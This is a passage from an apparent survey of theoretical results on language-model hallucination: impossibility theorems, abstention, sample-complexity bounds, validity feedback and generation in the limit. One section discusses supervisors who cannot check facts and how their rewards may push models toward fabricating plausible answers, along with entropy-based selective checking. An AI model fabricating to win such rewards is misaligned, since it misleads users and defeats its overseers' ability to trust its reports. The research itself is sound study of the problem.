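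Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model hallucinates for infinitely many questions. They then prove that, whatever the truth is and whichever questions users tend to ask, a certain training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Both results can hold because the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can together make up a tiny share of what people ask.

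The positive result has two conditions:

- **Quality.** Every answer in the training data must be acceptable, and the training questions must be a random sample of the questions that users will ask.
- **Quantity.** There must be enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, developers also need some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

The training method in the proof is rote memorization. The program stores every question in its training data with its answer, and returns an empty string for any other question. As the data grow, the stored questions come to include nearly everything users ask.

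The amount of data needed is enormous. Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, and only 0.5% of them are longer than 20 characters, about the length of "capital of mongolia". To be 99% sure of a hallucination rate below 1%, the proof requires about 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that a better method would not help much in the worst case, because without assumptions about language, the amount of data must grow exponentially with the length of the questions. They don't propose rote memorization as a practical method, but use it to argue that hallucinations in practice are caused by the data or the algorithm, not by the diagonal argument.

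Their memorizing program is much like the table in Kalai and colleagues' example, except that it builds the table from data. Its empty string is in effect an abstention. If we don't count that as an error, the program makes no errors however little data it has, because everything it has stored is acceptable. By the theorem, the share of questions it cannot answer approaches zero as the data grows. So this training procedure yields an error-free model and eventually a useful one, but it needs more error-free data than anyone could collect.

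If we do count empty strings as errors, the theorem guarantees an error rate close to zero, but not zero. Suzuki and colleagues argue that this is good enough in many fields, since information theorists routinely ignore failures whose probability can be made arbitrarily small, though they admit that it depends on the application. A chatbot with an error rate of one in a million will still give about a thousand false answers in a billion.

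### A world that differs from the training data

Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee also requires that users keep asking the kinds of questions that appear in the training data. Bowen Xu calls this a closed-world assumption and argues that it fails for any system that must handle an unbounded world and tasks that nobody specified in advance. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and concludes that it always will, but one day the farmer kills it.

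Bowen Xu distinguishes three sources of error. Sometimes the world changes. China's capital, for example, was once Chang'an and is now Beijing. Sometimes a model misremembers its training data, an error that further training can correct. And sometimes a model generalizes wrongly to a case its data did not settle. According to Xu, errors of this last kind are inevitable in an open world. Training a second model to detect them would not solve the problem, because the detector would also have to generalize to new cases.

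This is a philosophical argument more than a proof. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no way of generalizing is better than another unless we assume something about future cases. That shows that a model which generalizes can always turn out to be wrong, but not that it will.

A model could also abstain whenever it would have to generalize. Bowen Xu accepts that this would avoid many supposedly inevitable errors, but rejects it as a general solution because it would make the model little more useful than a database. We expect a system told that 1+1=2 and x\*2=x+x to work out 1\*2 instead of saying "I don't know". This example is less troubling than the turkey because the answer follows logically from the two statements, so a calculator can go beyond its stored examples here without risk. The turkey's prediction didn't follow from its experience, so a cautious system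 in its place would have abstained.

The open world also causes some trouble for the table of checked facts, since an entry that was true when someone checked it can later become false. Each answer could include a date, such as "In 2025, the capital of China was Beijing". The answers would then stay true but become less useful as they aged.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Some problems are ones no computer could solve even if the world never changed. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

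Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that results of this kind make hallucination inevitable. As Karpowicz summarizes their paper, they give two reasons why a model cannot find and remove all its own hallucinations: its training data are always incomplete, so it cannot verify every response, and a general method for detecting hallucinations would have to solve the halting problem. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, argues similarly that perfectly identifying what a user wants is an undecidable problem.

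But a model that cannot detect all its errors can still avoid making any if it can abstain. For example, a program can run any program it is given for a million steps, answer "It halts" if that program stops within this time, and answer "I don't know" otherwise. It never makes an error and answers many questions correctly, although it doesn't solve the halting problem. Similarly, a model can withhold all its false answers along with some true ones, without knowing exactly which are false.

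Suzuki and colleagues make a related point about mathematics. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. A model forced to answer "true" or "false" could not justify either answer from the axioms, but it can correctly say that they do not settle the question.

Imamura works out how much of the undecidability argument still holds when models can abstain. A consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others, and leaves the rest unsettled. We want a program that says "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. It may abstain on the unsettled statements, but it must always stop and give some response.

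Suppose such a program existed. The set of statements it answers "yes" to would include everything the theory proves and nothing it refutes, and a computer could always determine whether a statement was in the set. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. Any program that makes no errors must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. It must abstain on infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand and produce the program just shown to be impossible.

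A program that may run forever can do better by searching through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation. It will eventually answer every question that the theory settles. It will never stop on the other questions, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will come.

Imamura's theorem doesn't apply to every part of mathematics. For example, an algorithm can settle every statement about whole numbers that involves only addition. The theorem also concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. It has little bearing on birthdays, since a finite table can hold all of them.

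Under a theorem known as the consistent reasoning paradox, an AI can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. According to *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, for any computational budget there can be an AI that either answers correctly or says "I don't know". How often it abstains depends on how long it is allowed to compute.

### Limited storage and information from outside

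*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the diagonal argument and the halting problem with a limit on storage. The models in the paper assign probabilities to many possible outputs instead of giving one fixed output.

In their version of the diagonal argument, the correct answer to each model's question is any output except the one that the model is most likely to give. If that output is "I don't know", then "I don't know" is the one wrong answer. They also state that refusing to answer is a failure to complete the task. The proof's guarantee is also very weak. A model's most likely output must have a probability of at least 1 divided by the number of possible outputs, so with a billion possible outputs, the proof guarantees only that the hallucination probability is at least one in a billion.

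Their argument from the halting problem gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model assigned more than half its probability to the right answer for all but a finite number of programs. Someone could store the right answers for those exceptions in a table and use the model for the rest. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so every model must assign half or less of its probability to the right answer on infinitely many programs. But a model that says "I don't know" also fails by this measure, because it has not put its probability on the right answer.

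The storage limit is probably the most relevant to everyday use. A random string has no description shorter than itself, so a model cannot hold more random information than its size allows. One birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so the birthdays of eight billion people would take about 8.5 gigabytes, even without their names. Shi and colleagues give the example of asking a model to recite a particular paragraph of the novel *1984* word for word. They say a model without room for the exact text may paraphrase it or make something up. But the model could also abstain, as the table does when a question isn't in it.

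Shi and colleagues then prove that outside information can prevent otherwise unavoidable hallucinations. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that always answers certain questions correctly. For some truths, every ordinary model hallucinates, but a model that passes each question to an oracle and copies the answer never does. They see this as a theory of why retrieval, or looking up documents before answering, reduces hallucination.

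The proof follows almost directly from defining the truth as whatever the oracle returns. A real search engine can return false documents or none, and it cannot solve the halting problem. Retrieval therefore helps most with the storage limit, where the missing fact is written down somewhere and the model only has to find it.

Developers can also train the new information into the model. Shi and colleagues find that this takes fewer resources than lookups for facts that users need often. If training a fact into the model takes as many resources as 1,000 lookups, it uses fewer overall once users have needed the fact more than 1,000 times.

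### When parts of a model compete

Karpowicz looks for a limit inside the model, in how it combines what its parts have learned. The paper treats these parts as bidders in an auction, each of which has some knowledge and competes to influence the answer. Ideally, four things would be true:

- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The combined answer is no more confident than the parts justify.
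- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz uses a theorem from economics about auctions and similar mechanisms to prove that these four properties cannot all hold when the parts compete over a fact they share. A separate theorem concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. When a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts, the result is more confident than those contributions justify. The amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into parts.

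An overconfident answer can still be right, as when a model makes a lucky guess, and Karpowicz says explicitly that the theorems do not prove that any output is false. A model can avoid the excess confidence by saying less, but then it may give up the best answer its knowledge supports. In the example of the talks between two countries, refusing to answer would be safe, but the model could have told the user that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement.

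The table compares these results. The last column shows which question each result addresses: whether an error-free model can exist, whether training can find one, or whether one would be useful.

| Result | Main assumptions | Does abstention escape it? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues: base models make errors | The model is calibrated (small δ) | Yes, if the model abstains more often than its source text | Whether training can find an error-free model |
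| Xu and colleagues: every model hallucinates under some truth | Each input has one correct output, and the truth can be chosen to contradict the model | Yes, if the model never answers questions outside its training data | Existence, but only across all conceivable truths |
| Suzuki and colleagues: hallucinations can become negligibly rare | Error-free, representative data in enormous quantities | This is a positive result; if abstentions aren't errors, the memorizing program makes none | Whether training can find an error-free model, and its usefulness |
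| Bowen Xu: false generalization is inevitable (an argument, not a theorem) | The future may differ from the training data | Yes, but the model can no longer generalize freely | Usefulness |
| Banerjee and colleagues: models cannot remove all their hallucinations | The model has to answer even when it cannot verify the answer | Yes | Existence of an error-free model that answers everything |
| Imamura: error-free programs leave gaps | The program always stops, and the questions come from a rich enough formal theory | Yes, but the program must abstain on infinitely many questions that have answers | Usefulness |
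| Shi and colleagues: three limits on models without outside help | Refusing to answer counts as failure | Yes, if refusing is not a failure | Existence of an error-free model that answers everything |
| Karpowicz: four desirable properties conflict | Parts of the model compete over a shared fact | Partly; abstaining can mean giving up the best available answer | Usefulness |

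## How much data and feedback it takes to learn what is false

Some statements missing from a training text are false, and others are true but never came up. The text has no labels to tell them apart. So even if an error-free model exists, training can find it only with further information about which statements are true. This could be an assumption about what the set of true statements can look like, or validity feedback, meaning labels from a person or a program that show whether a given output is false.

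### What true examples leave open

In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) imagine a model trained on poems by four-year-olds and articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. It might learn the style of the articles but not how to write valid proofs. If invalid articles are harmful, the model would do better to produce only poems, but it cannot learn this without negative feedback.

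*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts that Natarajan proved in 1987 that a learner with only positive examples cannot learn even a half-plane, the set of points on one side of a straight line. The examples all lie on the correct side, but they don't show how far away the line is. A model could still generate some valid points without finding the line by choosing points between known examples, because any half-plane that contains two points also contains everything between them.

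Detecting hallucinations has the same difficulty. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector trained only on true statements typically cannot succeed. Adding labelled false statements makes detection possible whenever the candidate truths can be arranged in a list, even an endless one. The paper leaves open how many labels this takes.

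### Two models and no way to choose

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) treats the facts as a set of statements and the training data as a random sample from a source that produces only facts. A learner sees the sample and outputs a model. A proper learner has to pick its model from a fixed class, such as all the parameter settings of one network, while an improper learner can output any model.

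Suppose there are two lists of 100 statements with one statement in common. One list contains exactly the facts, but the learner doesn't know which. The class has two models, each of which picks statements at random from one of the lists. If the source produces only the shared statement, the learner can't tell from the data which list is true. A proper learner must choose one of the two models, and if it chooses the wrong one, 99% of its output will be false. An improper learner can avoid this by repeating only the shared statement.

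The source in this example is unusually uninformative, but Wu and colleagues prove that a more varied source can be just as little help to a proper learner. In their main theorem, statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. One model picks points from the left half and the other from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, along with a large but finite set of points in the right half. The source draws half its examples from the left half and half from the finite set. The other possible world is the mirror image. The left-half model makes no errors in the first world and only errors in the second, because a point picked from a continuous line has zero probability of belonging to a finite set.

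The learner can tell the two worlds apart only if an example repeats, since repeats come only from the scatter. With 1,000 examples and a scatter of two million points, the chance of any repeat is about 6%. Without a repeat, the data look the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the model that is always wrong. More data would eventually produce repeats, but Wu and colleagues can always choose a larger scatter, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible truth.

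Neither model in this class can abstain, however. A proper learner could avoid all errors if the class included a model that always did.

### What a limited range of possible truths buys

Wu and colleagues' positive result assumes that the learner knows in advance that the truth belongs to a certain collection of possible truths. How much this helps depends on the collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A collection "shatters" a group of statements if, for every way of labelling them true or false, some possible truth in the collection agrees with all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the collection shatters.

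Suppose the true statements are the points in some unknown interval on a line. An interval can contain both of two given points, either one alone, or neither, so intervals shatter any two points. They cannot shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. For the birthdays of a million people, the VC dimension is a million, because one proposed date for each person could be true or false in any combination, but two dates for the same person cannot both be true.

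If the truth belongs to a collection with VC dimension d, Wu and colleagues prove that an improper learner can keep its error rate below any target ε while its model is, with high probability, at least as informative as the source. (One measure of how informative a model is would be the share of its output that is not in the training data.) The number of true examples this takes is at most proportional to

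(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/chance of failure)) ÷ ε

The learner first discards every possible truth that leaves out one of the training examples. It then looks for the most informative model whose error rate would be below ε under every remaining one. The actual truth is always among those that remain, so the model's error rate is below ε however little data the learner has. More data rule out more possible truths, so the model can generate more. If the possible truths are intervals, for example, the learner can safely generate any point between the smallest and largest examples it has seen, and this range widens as examples accumulate.

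The method needs no labels because it relies on knowing the collection instead. Wu and colleagues point out that the collection could consist of every set of statements that some setting of a given neural network classifies as true, which has a finite VC dimension. But the VC dimension of a network generally grows with its number of parameters, so it can still be enormous. The developers would also need to know that some setting of the network classifies every relevant statement correctly.

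For some collections, the learner cannot do much better. Wu and colleagues prove that for every d, some collection with VC dimension d requires a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε. Suppose there are 2,000 doubtful statements, of which exactly 1,000 are true, and one statement that everybody knows is true. The source repeats the known statement 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 1,000 doubtful truths. A learner needs at least 50,000 examples on average to see 500 of these truths. The other 500 still make up 0.5% of the source's output. To match this, the learner must devote 0.5% of its own output to doubtful statements it hasn't seen. Of these 1,500 statements, 1,000 are false, so about 0.33% of the learner's output will be false.

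True examples are more informative if the source spreads them evenly. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies sources that produce every true statement equally often. True examples alone are then enough if running time doesn't matter, and the number needed grows with the VC dimension of the possible sets of true statements. The learner can pick the smallest of these sets that contains all its examples, because any large group of true statements outside it would probably have shown up in the examples. Real text is far less even, so a statement's absence is poor evidence that it is false.

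### Asking an oracle which outputs are invalid

Hanneke and colleagues give the learner random true examples and an oracle that can check whether any output is valid. The goal is a model that covers new true examples almost as well as the best fully valid model in its class and almost never produces invalid output.

Their first result is that a proper learner may need exponentially many queries, even with unlimited true examples and computing time. The models in the proof are uniform distributions over boxes in many dimensions. For example, each output could be a setting of 6,000 switches. Each model has a group of switches that it sets by separate coin tosses, and it leaves the others off.

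Of the 6,000 switches, 2,000 are safe, but the learner doesn't know which. A setting is invalid if at least 1,000 switches are on and any of them is unsafe. Every true example has exactly one switch on, and all 6,000 are equally likely, so the examples contain no information about which switches are safe. The best valid model uses the 2,000 safe switches and can produce a third of the true examples. To match it, the learner must choose at least 2,000 switches. If even one of these is unsafe, more than a quarter of the model's output will be invalid, because the unsafe switch is on half the time, and in more than half of those cases at least 1,000 switches are on. The learner therefore has to find exactly the 2,000 safe switches.

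Most queries give the learner no information. A setting with fewer than 1,000 switches on is always valid, and one with more than 2,000 on is always invalid. For the settings in between, Hanneke and colleagues construct a family of possible safe groups in which any two share fewer than 1,000 switches. A setting with at least 1,000 switches on can fit inside only one of these groups, so each query tests at most one of them. With d switches, the family has e^(d/216) groups, which is more than a trillion when d is 6,000. A learner that makes fewer than half as many queries as there are groups has less than a 50% chance of finding the right one.

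An improper learner can easily solve this by choosing a model outside the class that turns on one random switch. That model's output is always valid and matches the source perfectly.

Hanneke and colleagues also give a simpler example. Every model in the class outputs 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time. The source always outputs 0, and only one other number is valid. A proper learner has to find that number, which takes about as many queries as there are numbers, while an improper learner can output 0 every time.

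### An algorithm that leaves the class

Improper learners don't need such a convenient example. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many queries for any class of models:

1. Draw a sample of true examples and start an empty list of forbidden outputs.
2. Find the model in the class that best fits the true examples and cannot produce anything on the forbidden list.
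3. Generate outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one.
4. If none is invalid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the forbidden list and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of unsuccessful rounds, pick one of the candidate models at random and filter its output. Release an output only if at least one later candidate could also produce it, and otherwise substitute something known to be valid.

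The filter in step 5 takes the learner outside its class. It works because each later candidate had to avoid the errors that the oracle found in earlier ones. If the chosen candidate often produced invalid outputs that a later candidate could also produce, the oracle would very probably have flagged one of them, which would have ruled out that later candidate. The invalid outputs they share must therefore be rare. With R rounds and a target of ε, the proof keeps the rate of these shared outputs below ε/R for each later candidate, so the total is below ε.

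The filter also blocks few true outputs. It blocks a true output only if the chosen candidate is the last one that could produce that output. Each output has at most one such candidate, so the chance of having chosen it is at most 1 in R.

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the class, or with a VC dimension if the class is infinite. Suppose the learner may miss up to 10 percentage points more of the true examples than the best valid model, and at most one in 1,000 of its outputs may be invalid. The constants in the proof then give 320 rounds and the following numbers of queries.

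| Model class | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| One million models | 7 million | 2.2 billion |
| All settings of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

These totals are enough even in the worst case, so a real system might need far fewer labels. But they show that a polynomial number of labels can still be more than anyone could collect.

In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) looked for easier conditions and found that a limited number of queries is often enough when the set of valid outputs comes from a collection with finite VC dimension. If the source belongs to the model class, minimizing the log loss, as pretraining does, can ensure validity, and a stricter validity requirement adds little to the number of true examples needed.

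Feedback can also reduce the number of true examples needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The learner sees strings from one of several candidate languages and has to produce new strings from that language. For ten candidates of a simple type called partially ordered, each with a two-letter alphabet and a three-state description, the paper's upper bound on the number of examples needed is 2²¹, or about two million. If the learner can also ask five questions about whether a string belongs to the language, and gets truthful answers, the bound falls to 2¹¹, or 2,048. For context-free languages, which allow nested structure, no program can compute such a bound, with or without feedback.

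### Whether an abstention rule leaves the class

Hanneke and colleagues did not study post-training, so applying their results to it requires interpretation. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters of a fixed network design, which makes it a proper learner. If developers add a separate checker that replaces rejected answers with "I don't know", the combined system may not match any parameter setting of the original network, and in that sense it has left the class, much as the algorithm does in step 5. In an extension of the algorithm, Hanneke and colleagues let the model output a dummy symbol instead of something that might be invalid, which is close to abstaining.

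However, their filter comes with a guarantee, because the oracle has tested the candidates behind it. An ordinary checker has no such guarantee, because its judgments can be wrong. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, bounds the error rate of a system that generates a limited number of candidates, returns the first one its checker accepts, and abstains if the checker rejects them all. The error rate is at most the number of tries allowed times the probability that the checker accepts an invalid candidate. If that probability is one in 1,000 and the system allows ten tries, at most 1% of its responses will be errors. Allowing more tries reduces abstentions, but also gives the checker more chances to accept an invalid candidate.

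A network can also learn to abstain through its own parameters, in which case it remains in the same model class. This restriction may not matter much, because a large network can represent far more varied behavior than a box can. The box models could not be restricted to settings with one switch on, but a large network can represent a rule such as "answer these questions and abstain on those". The exponential lower bound is therefore probably a better guide to rigid classes than to large networks, though this doesn't show that a few labels are enough to train a large network.

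### Facts without a pattern

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that the number of examples needed to learn arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. If a million people's birthdays are equally likely to come up and the model always gives a date, it must have learned roughly 99% of them to keep its error rate at 1%.

Validity feedback is an especially slow way to learn birthdays, because learning that a guessed date is wrong rules out only one of 365 possibilities. Finding the right date takes about 183 guesses on average, so learning a million birthdays would take about 183 million labels, compared with a million entries in a list of the correct dates.

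Learning to avoid all false statements can take far fewer labels than learning to identify them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the learner knows that a large set of statements is true and is unsure about any number of others. The VC dimension is at least the number of doubtful statements, but a learner that uses only the known set never makes an error and doesn't need to learn anything about the rest.

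Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence score, and its developers want to choose one of 100 thresholds below which it will abstain. If one threshold produces no errors on about 760 randomly chosen questions with labelled answers, the developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, even after trying all 100. The number of questions needed does not depend on how many facts, such as birthdays, the model could be asked about. But if the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the only threshold without errors may be one at which the model abstains on nearly everything, including well-known facts such as Einstein's birthday.

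### Certifying a low error rate

Developers can estimate a model's error rate by checking a random sample of its answers. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. So if they find no errors among 3,000 answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. If they find one error, they need about 4.7/r answers for the same confidence. The last column assumes that checking an answer takes five minutes.

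| Target error rate | Answers to check if none is wrong | If one is wrong | Time to check if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 250,000 hours |

The last figure is about 125 years of full-time work. At that level, the graders' own mistakes would probably outnumber the model's. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that no finite test can certify an error rate of exactly zero, so they ask only that the rate be below a chosen limit.

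Checking takes much less work when a program can do it. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose compiler can test whether each formula is valid. Few claims about people or events can be checked this way. Developers also need new questions each time they retrain a model in response to its mistakes, because a model that has learned from a test may do better on it than on other questions.

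### When users ask different questions

A certificate applies only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose one in 5,000 of the questions developers sample from is about drug doses, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A test of 3,000 questions has about a 55% chance of including none about doses, in which case the model passes with no errors. If a hospital then uses the model and half its questions are about doses, the error rate is 50%.

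Wu and colleagues use a condition called smoothness to bound a model's error rate by comparing its output with its source, and the same reasoning applies to questions. If no group of questions is more than k times as common in use as in the sample, the error rate in use is at most k times the sampled rate. If k is 10, developers need 30,000 correct answers in a row, instead of 3,000, to certify an error rate of at most one in a thousand. In the hospital example, k is 2,500. There is no bound for a kind of question that never appears in the sample.

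### Supervisors who cannot check the facts

The calculations so far assume that somebody can tell whether an answer is true. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, consider supervisors who see only a model's text and don't always have the resources to check it. Their example is a question about the conclusions of Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusions, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. Their first theorem is that a model that sees only the question must respond the same way in both cases, and so cannot be honest in both.

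This theorem depends on a demanding definition of honesty. A model that abstains in both worlds states no falsehood, and fails the definition only because it should have answered in one of them. The theorem also assumes the same trained model in both worlds. In practice, the training data may mention the study in the world where it exists, so the model's parameters can differ between the two worlds.

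The second theorem is about learning and applies even if the model can look up documents. If checking a made-up answer would exceed the supervisor's budget in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward in each. The model therefore cannot learn from this reward to give the answer in one world and abstain in the other. Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which would push the model towards making things up.

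The conclusion follows only if the supervisor can never check the answer. A supervisor who could check a random 1% of such answers would sometimes give different rewards in the two worlds, and could make the penalty for a falsehood large enough to compensate for the rarity of checks. A supervisor who cannot check at all could still reward abstention over any unverified answer, and the model would then avoid falsehoods on these questions by never answering them. Mason and Anand also limit their claim to supervision during use and exclude training on examples that people have labelled in advance with as much time as they need, so the theorem does not show that post-training must fail.

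Adding more supervisors provably doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on. The proof doesn't cover arrangements in which a second supervisor goes back and inspects the original answer.

A supervisor who cannot check every fact may still be able to choose which answers to check. Mason and Anand put 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested how well different signals separated correct responses from fabrications, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so it tended to be higher for fabrications than for correct responses. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.757.

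Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Mason and Anand simulated a supervisor who checks 30% of them and replaces any fabrications with abstentions. Checking at random would have raised the figure to about 83%, if every error found was corrected. Choosing which responses to check by length raised it to 87.6%, since fabrications tended to be longer, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

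These models are small, and Mason and Anand warn that entropy thresholds tuned on their evenly divided questions will not transfer directly to other uses. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. For those questions, they checked whether the cited work existed, and the combined method reached 91.8%.

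## Whether a model can avoid all errors without saying less

For most collections of possible truths, theorists have proved that a learner that sees only true examples cannot avoid every error and still be able to say everything that is true, even with unlimited examples and computing time. They have also proved that adding examples labelled false makes it possible to do both.

### Generating true statements without identifying the truth

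*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. We can read each candidate as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true there. The adversary secretly picks one candidate and reveals its statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a statement that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that statement is true. The generator "generates in the limit" if all its outputs are true from some point on.

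*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an example, adapted here, in which the statements are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or all but one are. A generator that always names a number larger than any it has seen will eventually stop making errors. If 5 is the false number, the generator can name it only until the adversary reveals a true number above 5, which must happen soon because only four true numbers are smaller. But the generator never returns to the numbers it skipped, so if the adversary begins with 1,000, the generator will never name any number from 1 to 999.

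Identifying the truth is much harder. In this older task, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner must say which candidate is true and, from some point on, always be right. In the missing-number example, the adversary can defeat any learner. It withholds 1 and reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on until the learner guesses "all but 1". It then reveals 1 and withholds the next unseen number until the learner guesses that this one is false, and it keeps repeating this with the next unseen number. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are true, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

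In 1980, Dana Angluin showed which lists of candidates allow identification. Each candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. "All whole numbers" has no tell-tale if, for any finite set of numbers, the list includes a smaller candidate that contains them all. Few interesting lists meet Angluin's condition. Even the list of all regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize, does not.

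Yet Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning a list that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if it never ends. Their algorithm checks more candidates as examples arrive. It keeps a candidate if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every candidate earlier in the list that also contains them, and it generates from the last candidate in the list that it keeps. Eventually the examples rule out every candidate listed before the true one that lacks part of the truth. From then on, the algorithm keeps the true candidate, and any candidate it keeps from later in the list lies inside the true one. Its outputs are therefore true, but they may come from an ever smaller part of what is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator must give up breadth in this way.

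### Covering every true statement

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas treat a trained model as the set of statements it can output. The model has breadth if this set includes every true statement missing from its training data, and it is valid if the set includes nothing else. The training examples are drawn at random from a source that gives every true statement some chance of appearing. A training method achieves validity with breadth if the probability that the model has both properties approaches one as the number of examples grows.

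They prove that no training method can do this for a list that doesn't allow identification, however many examples it gets. The proof assumes that a program can determine whether the model can output a given statement. This is true of every model that produces text one token at a time, including today's language models. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same three authors, drops the assumption and shows that validity with breadth is possible exactly when identification is.

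This is because the adversary withholds a number until the model can no longer output it, then reveals that number and withholds another. All the numbers turn out to be true, but the model repeatedly becomes unable to output one of them.

The table compares four models in the missing-number example. None of them repeats a number that it has already seen.

| What the model can output | Errors if 5 is the false number | True numbers it leaves out |
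|---|---|---|
| Numbers above the largest seen | None after it sees a number above 5 | All unseen numbers below the largest seen |
| All numbers except the smallest unseen one | None after it sees 1, 2, 3 and 4 | One at a time if every number is true; eventually none if 5 is false |
| All numbers | It can always output 5 | None |
| All numbers except any labelled false | None after it sees the label on 5 | None |

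The second model never leaves out more than one true number, so validity can require omitting very little. For other lists, it requires omitting much more. In another example from Charikar and Pabbaraju, the statements are the positive and negative integers, and the truth is either all of them or all of them from some unknown starting point upwards. If the lowest number so far is −20, the model cannot determine whether −21 is true. A generator that eventually avoids errors whatever the starting point will keep leaving out infinitely many integers if all of them are true.

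Kalavasis and colleagues say a valid model has approximate breadth when it leaves out only finitely many truths. This is possible for the missing-number list but not for the regular languages. If the model must eventually stop changing, achieving approximate breadth is exactly as hard as identification. The second model in the table would never stop changing if every number were true, because it would have to update whenever the smallest unseen number appeared. Developers want training to settle on a finished model, so the result for models that must stop changing is probably closer to their situation.

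These definitions are strict, however, because they cover everything a model could ever output, no matter how rarely. A model that gave the false number once in a billion responses would not be valid, and a model that could never state one particular obscure truth would not have exact breadth. The theorem rules out perfection, but it doesn't imply that a model with nearly full breadth must make errors often enough for anyone to notice.

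### What labelled falsehoods add

In the missing-number example, the learner can treat every number as true until it receives a label such as "5 is false", which identifies the one false number. If there is a false number, its label eventually arrives. If there isn't, treating every number as true was already correct.

The same idea works for every countable list. Gold showed that a learner can always identify the truth if it sees every statement labeled true or false. The learner picks the first candidate that matches all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one differs from it on some statement, and the label on that statement eventually rules the candidate out. True examples alone can never rule out a candidate that contains the whole truth plus some falsehoods. *On the Limits of Language Generation* builds on Gold's method to achieve validity with breadth for every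 countable list, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

This theorem is the strongest formal case for feedback in post-training. It shows that labels let a learner do something that no amount of true text or computing power would allow for most lists, whereas Hanneke and colleagues studied how many queries a learner needs. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also see their impossibility result as evidence for post-training with human feedback.

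The theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a label and that every label is correct. Developers have much worse feedback than this. Human raters make mistakes, and in preference training they may not prefer the truer response. They also see only a tiny share of what a model could say.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many labels are enough, because the constants in its exponential rate depend on the unknown truth and on how often the source produces each statement. For example, if the labels arrive in numerical order and the false number is a trillion, the learner needs a trillion labels to find it, and if no number is false, the learner never gets a signal that it has seen enough.

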